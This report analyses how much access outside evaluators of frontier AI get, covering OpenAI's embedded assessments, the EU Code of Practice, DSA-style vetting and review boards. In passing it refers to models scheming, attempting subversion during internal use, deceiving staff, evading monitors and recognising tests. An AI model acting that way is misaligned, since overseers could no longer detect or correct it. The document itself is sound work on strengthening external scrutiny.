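In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research tests four claims that it says a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't reveal a tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

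The details of access matter for testing the claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Flagged cases can disprove the claim but can't confirm it, because a successful attempt might not have triggered a flag. Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged activity. If it read 10,000 such transcripts without finding an attempt, it could be 95% confident that attempts occurred in fewer than about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to about 300 in a million transcripts. The study could therefore make the claim more credible, but it couldn't establish that there were no attempts.

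Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it confirmed this in the logs or OpenAI attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours and misunderstandings, but it weakens testimony about things that left no written record.

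METR has deep access to a narrow subject. It can trace misbehaviour through a selected training run, something outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. It sets its own priorities within that run and can adapt its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than that of METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

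Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most serious risks appear during internal use, as Apollo argues, the public will miss some of the most useful findings.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make models safer, but it is weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than the other three assessments. By contrast, Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

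### Access by need or access like an employee's?

In its November announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says it gives assessors access to internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". This is very close to minimal sufficient access. Altman promised employee-like access in September, which is different because an employee's access doesn't depend on one agreed study. OpenAI can therefore meet its November standard without keeping Altman's promise.

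Most critics focus on Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. This matches OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire. She also said that none of the assessors gets access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Another dismissed researcher, Mikita Balesni, said that evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left.

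Internal messages are a good test of the two standards. METR can study misbehaviour in one training run without reading Slack messages, because transcripts and checkpoints are better evidence of what a model did. But if the question is whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the best evidence could be messages in which staff discuss skipping a test, and minimal sufficient access would have to include them. thezvi considers answering that question the main job of an embedded evaluator, and says none of the four assessments addresses it.

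The dispute is therefore largely about who chooses what evaluators study. A developer can openly refuse a permission, or it can agree only to studies that don't need that permission. In the second case, it can truthfully say that each evaluator got everything the study needed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Evaluators assessing a single training run can't check that allegation, even with full access to the run.

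Narrow questions also make chance discoveries less likely. Von Arx values conversations with employees because evaluators can learn from them what they have missed. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to warn them about a manager, for example, would probably stay silent. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but they have to know whom to ask for.

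Employee-level access also has drawbacks. It goes against least privilege, because evaluators get many permissions they may never use, and more people would see sensitive files. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that there are no established standards for embedded assessments. It expects the relationships to deepen over time. These are good reasons to start with a pilot, but Altman could have foreseen all of them when he made his promise.

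Under METR's October wording, evaluators would get the access that an employee *studying similar questions* would have. This is one way to combine the two standards, because access still depends on the question, but the company's own practice shows how much is necessary. If OpenAI's researchers need the training code to study misbehaviour, METR probably needs it too, and neither needs unreleased marketing plans. When a company says that a permission is unnecessary, evaluators can ask whether its own researchers work without it.

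A company can't copy an employee's permissions for an outside evaluator if no employee studies the evaluator's question. For example, it might have nobody whose job is to find out whether managers overrule safety staff. The evaluator then needs broad access to documents and people at the start, and can narrow its requests once it knows where the evidence is.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks, which would offer deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how their results affect release decisions. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access and take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or the board committee. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions,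 so readers can judge specific refusals.

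## Who decides what access is sufficient?

In practice the developer usually decides, because it controls the servers. Several codes, laws and standards now call for developers to give evaluators "appropriate", "adequate" or "sufficient" access, but they rarely specify which permissions a particular study should get or who settles a disagreement.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can also show this by other means. The Code's rules on evaluators are in its safety and security chapter. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk" under the Act, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

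| Resource | What the Code lists | How it qualifies this |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards | "As appropriate"; developers take security risks into account |
| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets, earlier test results | As appropriate for the risk and the method |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | The 20 days are an example of an appropriate period |
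| Other resources | Computing power for long and repeated runs; engineering help with bugs and refusals | "Adequate" |

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of systemic risk assessment" or mitigation. This is close to minimal sufficient access, because "suitable" rules out access too limited to answer the question and "necessary" rules out access beyond what the question requires.

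But the definition then allows developers to achieve the purpose through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, "appropriate" covers everything from querying a model to reading all its activations. The glossary doesn't define "adequate".

An evaluator that wants gradients to search for jailbreaks can point out that the Code lists them. The developer can reply that the Code lists them only "as appropriate", and that testing with handwritten prompts is current best practice. Both have read the text correctly. Similarly, a developer that allows one week for testing can argue that, under the Code, 20 days is appropriate only for "most" cases and that its own is an exception.

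The developer also makes the initial decision on whether any outsider tests the model before release. It can skip outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model meets this standard only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on quick benchmarks, and no known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and fails to appoint qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could fail to appoint anyone because its terms are unattractive, and the Code's text doesn't clearly rule this out.

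The Code's requirements are firmer after a model's release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may not train on the evaluators' test data without permission.

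### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission a power that evaluators lack. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has received are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the law, or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

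The Commission must state the purpose and reasons for its request. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act doesn't define "appropriate technical means", but it lets the Commission decide whether an evaluation needs access to a model's activations. A developer that disagrees can go to court. A university team has no power to demand access, and it benefits from the Commission's power only if the Commission appoints its members as experts or happens to investigate the same question.

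### AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. The forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations, and Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI at its public launch. The standard requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Like minimal sufficient access, it ties access to the question being studied, but someone still has to judge what is sufficient.

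SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, decides for itself whether its access is sufficient. It requests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, including its tools and safeguards, and another without filters or safety training. It discloses in its reports which versions it had for each test. If it thinks its access was insufficient to assess something relevant, it says so publicly.

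AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information. Under SecureBio's version of these rules, developers can identify confidential business information for redaction but can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

These are good rules, but they bind the evaluator and not the developer. Anthropic's three-level system, for instance, puts narrow reviews such as SecureBio's at the level where publishing requires Anthropic's permission. If those terms cover a whole report, SecureBio would need Anthropic's agreement to keep its promise to disclose insufficient access.

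Outsiders also find it hard to check whether evaluators meet the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects using public documents. Contract terms were undisclosed, so the paper had to judge access and independence from what those documents showed. It adds that AEF-1, which was designed for outside tests of developers' systems, fits some of the projects imperfectly.

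### American laws and the White House accord

So far, US state laws do more to make developers describe outside evaluation than to regulate the access evaluators get. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could comply even if it gave those evaluators only a chat page. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

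The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company that signed. Having an auditor doesn't determine what the auditor may see. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor who is refused transcripts can't use it to obtain them.

### Matching access to the assurance claimed

Another approach is to judge access by the conclusions it can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors need more access for broader audits and higher levels. That access can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

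At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information and examine more of the company's practices. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1, which it calls the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

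Suppose a company claims that its monitoring covers every AI agent it uses internally. An auditor who reads the company's description and tests the monitor on a few agents can say only that the claim is consistent with what the company supplied. To say that no agents are missing, the auditor needs a second source, such as server records of every agent that ran. If the company refuses to share those records, the auditor can still publish the weaker conclusion.

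This labelling helps make refusals visible, because a developer that gives little access can't claim high assurance. But a label doesn't determine how much assurance a model needs. If a model could help someone build a weapon, an honestly labelled AAL-1 audit might still be far too weak. The paper calls the choice of level complex. Many of its authors work for organisations that would conduct such audits, so they have an interest in demand for deeper ones.

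The paper also proposes that findings expire automatically when their main assumptions stop holding. That would help in cases like GPT-5.5, where OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI couldn't properly test the final version.

### Four possible deciders

Someone still has to choose the level of confidence and settle disputes about permissions. The main candidates have different strengths:

| Decider | What it knows best | What could distort its judgement | What it can do in a dispute |
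|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its systems, secrets and security | Its sales and reputation | Withhold access |
| Evaluator | Its method and what the method requires | A wish for more access, or fear of losing future work | Decline the work or publish its limits |
| Regulator | The law and the public interest at stake | Political pressure or too few specialists | Order access, if the law allows it |
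| Independent review board | Both sides' arguments | Dependence on whoever appoints and pays it | Whatever a contract or law empowers it to do |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" and says they can confirm safety claims, make methods more robust and add expertise. Developers have information that an outsider lacks, such as whether a set of logs also contains customers' data.

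But letting AI companies decide what access is sufficient would bring back part of the problem of companies evaluating themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. They can ask for too much access, because more access lets them do more interesting work and they don't bear all the harm from a leak. They can also ask for too little if they want the developer to invite them back.

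An independent board could hear both sides. In medicine, for example, Johnson & Johnson gave the YODA Project at Yale University the power in 2014 to decide which researchers receive data from the company's clinical trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accountants of public companies in the United States. It would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also hear disputes over access, though the paper's summary doesn't include that role.

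Who funds a review board also affects its independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers ways to separate who pays for evaluations from who conducts them, including a fund that pays qualified organisations. Such a fund could also pay for a review board, so that a developer couldn't cut the board's budget after losing a dispute.

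The decision doesn't have to belong to one party, because the quantities in the formula at the start of this report call for different kinds of knowledge:

- A regulator, or whoever else will rely on the result, is best placed to set c, the confidence required.
- The evaluator knows most about C(q, A), how confidently its method can answer the question with given permissions.
- The developer knows most about R(A), the expected harm from granting those permissions, at least where the harm would come from theft or a leak.
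- A board can settle disagreements about the last two.

In the earlier hacking example, suppose the evaluator asks for raw chains of thought. The developer shouldn't be the final judge of whether the evaluator needs them, because that is a question about the evaluator's method. But the developer can show that downloads are too risky and offer to display the text on its own screen. The board then only has to decide whether reading on screen is good enough for the study.

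### A precedent from social media

The EU already has a procedure for requests of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lets "vetted researchers" apply for non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator, not the platform, decides whether to grant access. The Irish regulator has an especially large role because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

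Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that the data and the time they ask for are "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research", and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

Once the regulator has approved a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. Potential embarrassment from the results isn't a valid reason. The platform must also propose another way to supply the data or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

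The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, so it has a short record. There is more evidence on a related rule, under which researchers apply directly to platforms for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this process burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data.

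These cases are good evidence against letting a company handle requests alone, even when the law requires it to grant them. They are weaker evidence on whether a regulator would decide well. They also show that enforcement can be slow, since the Commission fined X almost two years after opening its investigation.

Slow decisions would be a bigger problem for AI models. A DSA regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application, four times as long as a 20-day evaluation. By then the developer may have released the model and started testing the next one. A regulator for AI access could approve evaluators and standard bundles of permissions in advance, so that only disputed additions would need a decision during the test.

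The DSA's conditions would also need changes. A for-profit auditor might fail the requirement to be independent of commercial interests. Platforms mostly supply existing records, whereas an AI developer might have to let a researcher fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards. That is more dangerous than sharing most datasets, so a regulator would need to set stricter conditions.

### When the developer has something to hide

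The most serious objection to minimal sufficient access is that a developer can easily withhold anything embarrassing by saying the evaluator doesn't need it. If a developer knows that one set of transcripts shows its model deceiving staff, it can approve access to every other set and call that one irrelevant. The evaluator can hardly prove that the set is relevant without reading it.

A developer that refuses a permission should say in writing whether it thinks the permission is unnecessary, too dangerous or commercially sensitive, because each claim calls for a different reply. The evaluator can explain its method if the developer thinks the permission is unnecessary, or offer better safeguards if the developer thinks it is too dangerous. If the reason is commercial, a clean team or an enclave may solve the problem. The developer should also have to propose an alternative, as under the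 EU's Digital Services Act.

A record of refusals could reveal a pattern. For example, a developer might allow fine-tuning in 18 of 20 studies of general ability but only 3 of 10 studies of its safeguards. The difference might be justified, since someone who learns how to defeat safeguards can do more damage. But a review board would have good reason to examine the seven refusals.

Appeals work only if they are fast, because they use up testing time as negotiations do. The agreement could pause the testing period during an appeal, or let the evaluator read the disputed material on the developer's premises until the board decides. Neither would help much if the developer could release the model anyway and cite the unfinished evaluation as evidence of safety, so the agreement should forbid that.

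Evaluators also need protection after their work begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends clear access rights in the contract, partly so that a developer can't restrict access during a review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. It also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

If the developer still refuses, the evaluator should be free to publish what it couldn't check. In the hacking example, the evaluator could report that it asked for the chains of thought, the developer refused, and it therefore can't tell whether the model recognised the test. This reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

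Evaluators aren't always free to publish without the developer's approval. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its public post. METR's disclosure of this condition helps, but readers still can't know what METR would have published without it. Transluce's plan to publish what OpenAI declined during its November pilot is a better approach.

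These replies make an unjustified refusal more visible and more damaging to the developer, but they don't force the developer to reveal anything. They probably matter most to a company that wants customers or regulators to rely on the evaluation. A company that doesn't care about the result can ignore them, and then only a legal power such as Article 92 would be of much use.

### Research that can't state its needs in advance

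Researchers can request minimal sufficient access only if they can say in advance which permissions they need to answer their question. An interpretability team that doesn't yet know which layer matters can't specify those permissions.

Researchers would find it difficult to show that a permission is necessary for finding something nobody has thought of, so a strict test of necessity would reject open-ended studies and favour those that look for known problems. The EU Code contains a version of this conflict, since it calls for open-ended testing that can identify unexpected behaviours but defines appropriate access partly by what is necessary.

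Staged access is a partial answer, in which the team starts with a small set of permissions and gets more when its findings justify them. It might first examine a random sample of activations from one model, then ask for the layers where it sees an unusual pattern. At each stage, the team can justify its request better than it could have at the start.

Approving access in stages takes time, however. If a study has four stages and each approval takes five business days, the approvals alone take 20 business days. Agreeing on triggers in advance makes this faster, but only for results that someone anticipated. The agreement should therefore also include a general trigger, such as a result that neither side can explain, and name a person to decide quickly when it occurs, as in the hacking example.

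The alternative is to give a few trusted teams broad access for a limited period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. It also suggests least-privilege access, company-managed devices, activity logs and session limits. As in METR's October proposal, access would depend on the team's role, so an assessor of alignment risks could browse all alignment transcripts without justifying each one.

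*Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge. This seems right for work on the developer's own systems, but it is much harder to justify for material that leaves those systems, which a team should have to request separately.

Broad access weakens the limit on what researchers can use, but avoiding all unnecessary access requires knowing beforehand what is necessary, which a team doing exploratory research can't do.

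### Researchers without an agreement

If only a few trusted teams get broad access, they gain a lot of influence over what the public knows about AI. In their 2024 position paper, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson list concentration of power among the concerns that access decisions should address. A developer that gives its most capable model only to a small group also gives that group an advantage over everyone else, including researchers who might disagree with the group's findings.

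Selection rules can exclude researchers with few resources. The EU Code's suggested qualifications for members of evaluation teams include a relevant PhD, a published and widely used test, or three years of relevant work. The Code accepts equivalent experience, but outside evaluators also need proper security, which costs money. A small university group in a poorer country may have a good question and still fail to qualify.

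Public records don't show how often this happens. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* covers twelve projects, several of them African, but the documents it drew on don't make clear whether participants that ran no tests had chosen another role or lacked the means. Published selection criteria and a secure facility shared by several universities would help. Developers could also reserve some places for teams they haven't worked with before.

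Many researchers have no agreement with the company whose model they study and test public models through ordinary accounts. The company's terms of service may forbid the jailbreaks they need to try, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. Companies would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbour), and would not suspend those people's accounts for such research (a technical safe harbour).

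To offer the technical protection, a company has to distinguish researchers from criminals who send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval leaves less of the choice to the company, but it again favours researchers backed by a recognised institution. Appeals are open to more people, but only after a suspension has stopped their work.

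The EU Code has a safe harbour for the independent evaluators who get access after release. Developers may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing findings, provided that they meet five conditions. They must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally access, change or use confidential user data unlawfully
- intentionally create significant risks to public safety
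- use their findings as a threat
- ignore the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, for example if disclosure would materially increase the risk. This is a clearer right to publish than most evaluators' contracts are known to contain. But someone who tests a model without going through the developer's selection process can't count on it.

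*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that safe harbours should depend on following established best practices, so that bad auditors remain liable for harm they cause. That is reasonable for auditors with contracts and legal advice, but a student who finds a jailbreak by accident needs conditions that are short and public. Even a generous safe harbour covers only tests that a researcher can already run. It doesn't give access to logits, activations or an unreleased model.
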